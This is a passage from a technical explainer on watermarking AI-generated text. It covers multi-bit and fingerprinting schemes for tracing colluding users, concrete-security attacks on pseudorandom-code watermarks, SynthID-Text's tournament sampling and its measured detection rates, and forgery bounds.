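The same bound must also hold in Game 0, up to a negligible amount. An efficient program can check whether a text approximates k blocks and whether some position is missing, since it needs only the prompts, the responses and the positions. If this event were noticeably more likely in one game than in the next, a distinguisher could run the adversary, perform the check and distinguish Wat₀ from the model.

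Since L is at most polynomial in λ, ln L is of order log λ, so the number of blocks is O(Lλ). For a three-bit message, 12 surviving blocks miss at least one position about 2.3% of the time. Lowering this probability to e^(−20), about two in a billion, requires 64 blocks, and lowering it to e^(−128) requires 388.

If the application tolerates blanks, far fewer blocks are enough. For blanks in at most a fraction δ of the positions, the requirement falls to

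k = L · ln(1 / (δ − √((λ + ln 2)/(2L)))),

provided L is large enough for the difference in the brackets to be positive. With 10,000 positions, λ = 128 and δ = 1/2, this is about 8,700 blocks, compared with about 1.4 million for recovering every bit.

The new scheme inherits undetectability and soundness from the zero-bit scheme. Its Ver can flag a text if the zero-bit Ver flags it under any of the 2L keys, so one surviving block is enough for detection, as before. Reading the message requires more text.

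### Why user numbers fail against collusion

*Provably Robust Multi-bit Watermarking for AI-generated Text* (Qu, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) proposes embedding a user's ID in the text as a string of bits. The ID is enough to trace a user acting alone, and the block count above applies with L = log₂ n for n users.

However, two users can combine their texts. Suppose user 6 (0110) and user 3 (0011) each generate a long text and publish a mixture. Their numbers agree in the first and third positions, so Extract reads those correctly as 0 and 1. In the second and fourth positions, both keys flag the text. If Extract outputs 0 in such conflicts, it returns 0010 and the provider wrongly accuses user 2. If it outputs 1, it returns 0111 and the provider wrongly accuses user 7.

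However, at any position where all the colluders' numbers have the same bit, Wat has never used the other key for them, so by soundness Extract returns either that bit or a blank. A *fingerprinting code* needs only this restriction, known as the *marking assumption*. The code assigns each of n users an L-bit codeword so that a tracing algorithm can identify at least one of c colluders from any string they could produce under the assumption.

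Tardos (2003), in *Optimal Probabilistic Fingerprint Codes*, gave a code whose length is O(c² log(n/ε)), where ε is the probability of error, and proved that no code can be shorter by more than a constant factor for reasonable error probabilities. It uses a secret probability pᵢ for each position i, usually close to 0 or 1, and gives each user a 1 there with probability pᵢ. Wherever the recovered string has a 1, each user scores

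- √((1 − pᵢ)/pᵢ) if their own bit is 1, and
- −√(pᵢ/(1 − pᵢ)) if it is 0.

The tracing algorithm accuses everyone whose total score exceeds a threshold. An innocent user's score at such a position has mean pᵢ√((1 − pᵢ)/pᵢ) − (1 − pᵢ)√(pᵢ/(1 − pᵢ)) = 0 and variance 1, so the total has a standard deviation of at most √L. Under the marking assumption, the colluders' combined score grows in proportion to L, so at least one of them has a score of order L/c. That score exceeds an innocent user's random variation, which is of order √L, once L is a sufficiently large multiple of c².

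### The games for tracing and false accusation

The multi-user scheme makes each user's codeword the message in their responses. Its Trace algorithm runs Extract and gives the result to the code's tracing algorithm. Two games with the same opening define its security:

1. The challenger runs Gen for n users.
2. The adversary controls a set C of at most c users. It sends prompts to Wat in any of their names and may choose each one after reading earlier responses.
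3. The adversary outputs a text x̂.

In the *tracing* game, the adversary wins if x̂ approximates at least k blocks of the responses and Trace names nobody. In the *false accusation* game, it wins if Trace names someone outside C. A secure scheme therefore names at least one colluder and no one outside C, except with negligible probability. It can't guarantee naming every colluder, because a member of C might have contributed nothing to x̂.

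With Tardos's code, innocent users are safe even if x̂ is too short to trace, because their scores average zero whatever string Extract returns. In the game, however, the adversary sees only responses to users in C. If a spammer copies a generated article that someone else has published, Trace returns the account that generated it, and the provider would need other evidence to show who misused the article.

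### Blocks and running times

Tardos's original code has 100 · c² · ⌈ln(n/ε)⌉ bits. The table below uses this length with ε = 10^(−6) and gives the number of surviving blocks needed to reduce the probability of a missing position to e^(−20). The second column is for plain user numbers.

| Users | No collusion | Two colluders | Five colluders |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 224 | about 244,000 | about 1.6 million |
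| 1 million | 460 | about 328,000 | about 2.2 million |
| 1 billion | 702 | about 414,000 | about 2.7 million |

The number of users has little effect on the code's length, which grows logarithmically with the number of users but quadratically with the number of colluders. Blayer and Tassa, in *Improved Versions of Tardos' Fingerprinting Scheme*, show that choosing the constants more carefully shortens the code by a factor of about four. Boneh, Kiayias and Montgomery (2010), in *Robust fingerprinting codes*, give a code that still works when some positions are blank. Cohen and colleagues use this code in their multi-user theorem because tolerating blanks reduces the number of blocks per position from ln L + λ to a small constant. The code must be longer to tolerate blanks, which offsets part of the saving.

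Checking an unwatermarked text takes 2L runs of Ver₀. Trace takes the same runs plus about nL additions to compute every user's score. With a million users and two colluders, L is 11,200, so Ver₀ runs 22,400 times, compared with a million times if each user had a separate key. The 11 billion additions take seconds on an ordinary computer.

For small services, separate keys are better. With 1,000 users and two colluders, the fingerprinting scheme needs 16,800 runs of Ver₀, while separate keys need 1,000. Separate keys also let the service trace a user from a single surviving block, and they need no special protection against collusion because each colluder's blocks are watermarked with that colluder's own key. The fingerprinting scheme saves detection time only when the number of users n is much larger than c² log n, and it needs far more text.

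Practical schemes work on much shorter texts, but without such proofs. *WeaveMark* (2026) reports a match rate of 71.17% for 32-bit messages in 200-token texts, compared with 19.40% for an earlier method, BiMark, both at a 1% false-positive rate for detection. The generic construction would need 751 blocks for a 32-bit message. With the constants that Christ, Gunn and Zamir proved, a single block at λ = 128 takes about 128,000 tokens even if every bit is a fair coin flip, and far more in ordinary text. But a 71% match rate would be a weak basis for closing someone's account, and *Look It Up* (Janas, Morawiecki and Pieprzyk, 2026) still describes attributing short texts as a challenge for existing methods.

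Fingerprinting codes can also be used when the provider distributes the model itself. *Plug-and-Play Multi-Licensee Robust Watermarking for Mixture-of-Experts LLMs* (2026) uses Tardos-style codes to mark each licensee's copy, so that licensees who average their weights to obscure the marks can still be traced, provided the coalition is no larger than a chosen size.

### Without undetectability

The construction can still be used with a zero-bit scheme that lacks undetectability, such as the green lists of Kirchenbauer and colleagues. The parts of the proof about unused keys and surviving blocks don't rely on undetectability, so Extract still reads every position for which a block survives. But if users can notice the bias under one key, they can also notice it in the combined scheme, so the construction no longer guarantees text quality.

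Without undetectability, the guarantee about missing positions also fails, because someone who can tell which blocks share a key can delete exactly those. With a 20-bit user number, each position has about 5% of the blocks, so deleting one position's blocks erases a bit, however long the remaining text is. With an undetectable scheme, someone with 10,000 blocks could delete 95% of them and Extract would still recover the whole number, because the remaining 500 exceed the 460 required. Without undetectability, the proof covers only editors who delete fewer blocks than the rarest position has, or who choose deletions without regard to the keys.

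## What negligible error means at real text lengths

A negligible function can exceed a non-negligible one at λ = 128, so a provider choosing a watermark needs concrete bounds. *Concrete security* gives bounds of the form "an adversary who performs T operations and sees q responses succeeds with probability at most ε". Cryptographers often summarize such a bound as a *security level*. A scheme has s bits of security if the best known attack takes about 2^s operations, and the usual target is 128 bits. At a trillion operations per second, 2⁴⁶ operations take about 70 seconds and 2⁷⁵ take about 1,200 years.

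An asymptotic proof does not determine any of these numbers. For example, the theorem for Christ and Gunn's pseudorandom code allows a secret of any length that grows at least as fast as log² n, where n is the length of a codeword. Both log² n and one tenth of log² n qualify. At n = 2¹⁷ bits, the first gives a secret of 289 bits and the second gives 29, few enough for someone with the encoding key to try every possibility in seconds. The theorem holds in both cases because it describes what happens as n grows. To choose n, a designer has to know how much computation the best attacks need at particular sizes.

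### Attacks on pseudorandom codes

Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Cryptanalysis of LDPC-Based Pseudorandom Error-Correcting Codes*, calculated these costs for the code built on hidden parity checks. Christ and Gunn do not specify n or λ for text, so Wang and colleagues chose their own values. They allowed codewords of up to 2¹⁷ bits, enough for 4,096 tokens at 32 bits each, and took the claimed security level to be log₂ of the number of possible parity checks of weight t. They also examined the image watermark that Gunn, Zhao and Song built from the same code in 2024.

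| Watermark | Codeword length | Check weight t | Claimed level | Level found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text | 2¹⁷ bits | 3 to 14 | 48 to 202 bits | at most 75 bits |
| Images | 2¹⁴ bits | 3 to 7 | 39 to 86 bits | below 46 bits |

Two of their attacks recognise the watermark and one removes it. In the weakest settings, recognising it took about 2²² operations, or four million.

Parity checks of higher weight t raise the claimed security level but make the code more sensitive to errors. For the proof's detector to accept a codeword, half of the bias (1 − 2p)^t must exceed r^(−1/4), where p is the error rate and r is the number of checks. At n = 2¹⁷, an error rate of 7.4% allows weights up to 14. At 20%, the limit is 4, where the claimed level is only 63 bits. At 45%, the rate for text in which only one bit in ten is random, the detector would reject codewords even if each check covered a single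 position. Errors from embedding a codeword in ordinary text therefore force the designer to use low weights, which are easy to attack.

Security increases slowly with codeword length. At n = 2²⁴, the removal attack takes at most about 2¹²² operations, whatever the weight. Reaching 128-bit security therefore requires more than 2²⁴ bits of text, or about a million GPT-4 tokens at 17 bits each.

These levels apply to an adversary who has the encoding key. A company that watermarks its own chatbot would keep that key secret, so the attacks as described do not directly threaten it. One of the attacks also depends on a flaw in the key-generation procedure, and Wang and colleagues propose a fix.

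### Codewords in real text and images

They also made what they believe is the first implementation of the text scheme on a real language model. A 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model wrote responses of 1,024 tokens, with each token encoded as 18 bits. They varied the *temperature*, a setting that makes unlikely tokens more probable when raised. At temperatures of 1.0 and 1.2, the key holder's detector could not find the watermark. At 1.4, it found the watermark in 60% of the responses, but the text was hard to read and often mixed languages. At 1.6 and 1.8, detection improved further, but the text became almost unreadable.

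Readable text from this model did not have the entropy the theorem requires. The detector's strict threshold is part of the problem. With 17,510 checks of weight 3, it tolerates an error rate of about 22%. A threshold five standard deviations above one half would tolerate about 33%, still far below 45%.

Images avoid this problem because the signs that carry the codeword are fair coin flips whatever the prompt. Wang and colleagues found errors in only 7.4% of the bits recovered from finished images. The low error rate partly explains why Tripwire-WM, which Wang, Sun and colleagues built on the same image watermark, accepted nearly all genuine images.

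Detection works well for images, but the computational guarantee is weak. Most of the original image experiments used checks of weight 3, with a claimed security level of 39 bits. The original paper suggests weight 7 for cryptographic undetectability, but the measured level at that weight was still below 46 bits.

### A signature in a thousand tokens

The public-key scheme of Fairoze and colleagues relies on an ordinary digital signature, whose security cryptographers have studied for much longer. Its main drawback is length. In their implementation, a signature takes 328 bits, or 360 with enough error correction for two faulty segments, and each segment of text carries one or two of these bits.

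The implementation measures segments in characters because retokenizing a finished text does not always recover the tokens the model generated. The formal definitions assume that Ver receives the original tokens. One signature took about 1,000 tokens of text with 16-character segments and about 2,000 with 32-character segments.

Putting more bits into each segment shortens the text but requires more attempts. If each segment has ℓ characters and carries β bits, Wat expects to generate

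2^β · (signature length / β) · ℓ

characters, including those it discards. For 328 bits and ℓ = 16, this is about 10,500 characters whether β is 1 or 2, because halving the number of segments exactly offsets the doubled attempts. At β = 3 the total would rise by a third.

In the experiments, the model could not end its response until the signature was complete. An ordinary chatbot has no such constraint, so a 500-token answer would carry only part of a signature and Ver would not flag it.

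Fairoze and colleagues take detection to follow from the construction and focus their measurements on quality and speed. GPT-4 Turbo rated 250 completions for each setting on a scale from 0 to 100. Every method, including the model without a watermark, averaged between 27 and 40. The test showed no loss of quality, but individual scores varied so widely that it could easily miss a small one.

Detection took about 0.01 seconds, but the program already had the signature's starting point. Searching for that point would take time proportional to the text's length. The secret-key scheme of Christ, Gunn and Zamir took 10 to 10,000 seconds to detect its watermark. It was also slower at generating text, mostly because it converts tokens to bits.

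The comparison used the secret-key scheme with λ = 16. A seed with 16 bits of entropy protects very little, since the bound on repeated seeds, q²/2 · 2⁻¹⁶, reaches one half after 256 responses. But the detection threshold of 16 standard deviations is stricter than most uses require, with a false-alarm rate of roughly one in 24 million. In text with 1.7 bits of entropy per token, the average score would reach this threshold only after about 3,100 tokens.

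### SynthID-Text and the games it meets

The watermarks that companies have deployed on a large scale have measured error rates rather than negligible ones. Google has used SynthID-Text in Gemini since 2024. Anthropic's watermark uses the same approach. *Watermarks Without Verification* (Nemecek, Chaudhary and Ayday, 2026) reports that Anthropic's watermark covers all text from Claude models released after 2 August 2026 and that users cannot turn it off.

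SynthID-Text chooses each token by a tournament. It draws candidate tokens from the model's distribution and uses the secret key and the preceding tokens to give each one a pseudorandom number, called a g-value. It then compares candidates in pairs, and the one with the higher g-value advances to the next layer, which uses different g-values. The default is 30 layers with two candidates per match, according to *Can LLM Watermarks Robustly Prevent Unauthorized Knowledge Distillation?* (2025).

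Suppose that g-values are 0 or 1 and that "overcast" and "grey" each have probability one half. If the first layer gives "overcast" a 1 and "grey" a 0, "overcast" loses only when both candidates are "grey", so its probability rises to 3/4. A second layer with the same g-values raises it to 15/16. In general, a layer that gives the two words different g-values changes the probability p of "overcast" to either 1 − (1 − p)² or p². Both are equally likely over the choice of key, and their average is p, so the watermark favours neither word on average. But under any particular key, 30 layers almost always push the probability close to 0 or 1.

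The layers also become less useful as the choice narrows. A layer has an effect only if the two candidates differ, which happens half the time at the start, 37.5% of the time once the odds are 3 to 1, and 12% once they are 15 to 1. *More Haste, Less Speed* (2026) proves that the detectability each layer adds declines in this way for all existing watermarks that stack distortion-free layers. It describes the original SynthID-Text paper's theoretical analysis as limited to tournament sampling and *collision entropy*, which measures how likely two independent draws are to be the same.

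This is enough to compare SynthID-Text with the formal games:

- **A single response.** The non-distortionary version preserves the distribution of one response, averaged over keys. It leaves the watermark out where a context repeats. A distortionary version gives up this guarantee for a stronger signal.
- **Undetectability.** The guarantee does not extend to many queries. Under a fixed key, a user who repeats the weather prompt 20 times would see "overcast" almost every time or "grey" almost every time, so the distinguisher wins. Nemecek and colleagues note that implementations reduce this repetition by varying the seed.
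- **Soundness.** If a text does not depend on the key and its contexts do not repeat, its g-values look random. The detector's operator can then calculate a false-positive rate and choose a threshold.
- **Robustness and unforgeability.** Neither the distribution guarantee nor the entropy analysis involves an adversary who edits text or tries to forge the mark. The evidence on editing comes from experiments, in which sampling-based watermarks largely survive light edits but paraphrase and translation weaken them substantially.

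### From p-values to detection rates

A detector for a statistical watermark typically reports a p-value. *TextSeal* (2026) calculates it for SynthID-Text by adding up all N g-values to get a sum S, then forming

Z = (S − Nμ₀) / (σ₀√N),

where μ₀ and σ₀ are the mean and standard deviation of one g-value in unwatermarked text. The p-value is the probability that a standard normal variable exceeds Z. With 30 layers, a text of 200 tokens has 6,000 g-values. If they are fair bits, about 3,000 will be 1s in unwatermarked text, with a standard deviation of about 39, and the text needs more than 3,090 for a p-value below 1%.

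This calculation assumes that the g-values are independent, but repetition breaks that assumption, and a proof of soundness has to cover repetitive texts too. If someone writes a ten-token phrase 20 times in a row, almost every g-value appears 20 times, which makes the sum's true standard deviation about 4.5 times as large as the formula assumes. A detector with a nominal false-positive rate of 1% would flag such a text about 30% of the time, unless it counts each repeated context only once.

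No public tool can test the deployed versions, so Nemecek and colleagues tested the open-source implementation on the open models Gemma-2-9B and Llama-3.1-8B. They used the non-distortionary configuration and set the threshold to flag 1% of unwatermarked outputs.

| | Gemma-2-9B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Prose detected at 200 tokens | 39% | 39% |
| Prose detected at 400 tokens | 59% | 56% |
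| Separation of watermarked and ordinary prose (0.5 is chance) | 0.78 | 0.82 |
| Separation of watermarked and ordinary code (0.5 is chance) | 0.55 | 0.57 |

The detector missed more than 40% of 400-token answers even at a 1% false-positive rate, which would flag 100 out of 10,000 human essays. At a false-positive rate of one in a million, it would detect only about 1% of those answers, according to a rough estimate that assumes scores vary about as much in watermarked text as in ordinary text. A deployed system could do better, because Nemecek and colleagues scored texts by the plain average of the g-values, while Google's reference implementation also includes a trained detector.

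Code gives the sampler few choices, so with the same sampling seed, 25% to 31% of programs were identical with and without the watermark. The watermark's measured effect on prose quality was no larger than that of changing the seed. The share of programs that passed their tests did not change significantly for Gemma but fell by 3.1 percentage points for Llama.

### A forgery bound that is not negligible

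Some researchers accept a bounded but non-negligible chance of forgery in exchange for a method that works with existing statistical watermarks. In *Mitigating Watermark Forgery in Generative Models via Randomized Key Selection*, Aremu, Hussein and colleagues (2025) give the provider r secret keys. Wat chooses one at random for each response. Ver tests a text with all r keys and accepts it as genuine only if it detects a watermark with exactly one key. If it detects a watermark with two or more, it reports a forgery.

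In their game, the adversary collects any number of responses without learning which key produced which response. It wins if it produces a harmful text that Ver accepts. They assume the provider's safety filters would never let the model write such a text, so any accepted one must be a forgery. If someone could trick the model into writing one, the watermark would be genuine and the game would not apply.

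The bound covers *blind* attackers, who cannot sort the responses by key. Suppose that the forged text triggers each key with the same probability p, independently of the others. Then exactly one key detects it with probability

r · p · (1 − p)^(r−1),

which is largest at p = 1/r. The adversary's chance of success is therefore at most (1 − 1/r)^(r−1). This equals 50% for two keys and 42% for four, and it never falls below 1/e, or about 37%, however many keys the provider uses. An adversary who could make ten independent attempts at 42% each would succeed at least once with a probability of more than 99%. Aremu and colleagues say explicitly that the bound does not establish cryptographic unforgeability.

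Their experiments gave much better results than the bound. With four keys, the success rate of the blind attackers they tested on harmful text fell from as much as 87% to as little as 1%. The formula suggests that this is because an attacker who learns from a mixture of responses picks up several watermarks at once, and a text that triggers each of four keys with probability 0.9 passes as genuine only 0.4% of the time. However, the bound does not cover an attacker who can separate the responses by key, or whose texts produce correlated detector responses.

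Testing four keys while keeping the total false-positive rate at 1% limits each key to a rate of about 0.25%, which raises the threshold from 2.3 to 2.8 standard deviations. Ver would also label about 0.75% of genuine responses to ordinary users as forgeries, because each of the three unused keys can produce a false positive.

### Assumptions about the model, the sampler and the key

The security proofs describe a language model more simply than a provider would, and the differences affect some guarantees much more than others.

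Low entropy per token leads to missed detections, and more capable models may make this worse. *How Good is Post-Hoc Watermarking With Language Model Rephrasing?* (2025) watermarks existing documents by having a language model rewrite them. Larger models preserved the meaning better, but small and medium-sized models produced stronger watermarks because their output had more entropy.

The definitions assume a single fixed model, but providers update theirs. This matters little for the scheme of Christ, Gunn and Zamir, because its proof covers every model and Ver uses only the key. Trained detectors are more fragile. *TextSeal* reports that the trained detector for SynthID-Text degraded sharply on text unlike its training data, and that it must be retrained for each new model, language or sampling method.

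The proofs assume that the server samples the unwatermarked parts of a text with true randomness. Real servers use a pseudorandom generator, which adds one more small step to the chain of games as long as the generator is secure and never restarts from the same state. Temperature matters more, because at a temperature of 0 the server always picks the most likely token, so every response has zero empirical entropy and no sound scheme can mark it.

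A provider that suspects its secret key has leaked can change it, but Ver must keep the old key to recognise earlier texts, and anyone who has that key can still forge text that appears to date from before the change. Frequent changes also weaken detection for statistical watermarks. With 12 monthly keys and a total false-positive rate of 1%, each key can have a rate of only 0.08%. By the same rough estimate as before, detection of 400-token answers would fall from more than half to about a quarter. A scheme with a false-positive rate of 2⁻⁶⁰ per key could use thousands of keys without noticeable effect.

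People outside the company can't check most of these conditions for deployed watermarks. Nemecek and colleagues point out that providers have not published how they calibrate their detectors, how strongly they apply the watermark, or whether they switch it off where entropy is low. Providers have not opened their key management to auditors either. No outside test could show whether a provider gives each customer a separate key to trace them. Anthropic says its watermark carries no identifying information.

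Regulation does not settle these questions yet. Since 2 August 2026, Article 50 of the EU AI Act has required providers to mark generated content in a machine-readable, detectable form. About 190 organisations have signed the accompanying voluntary Code of Practice, which accepts watermarking as one method and commits signatories to providing detection systems. According to Nemecek and colleagues, the code does not specify an evaluation protocol, an independent auditor or a shared way of checking text from different providers. Two providers can therefore both claim to have a working detector even if one tests it on 200 tokens at a false-positive rate of 1% and the other on 2,000 tokens at a rate of one in a million.
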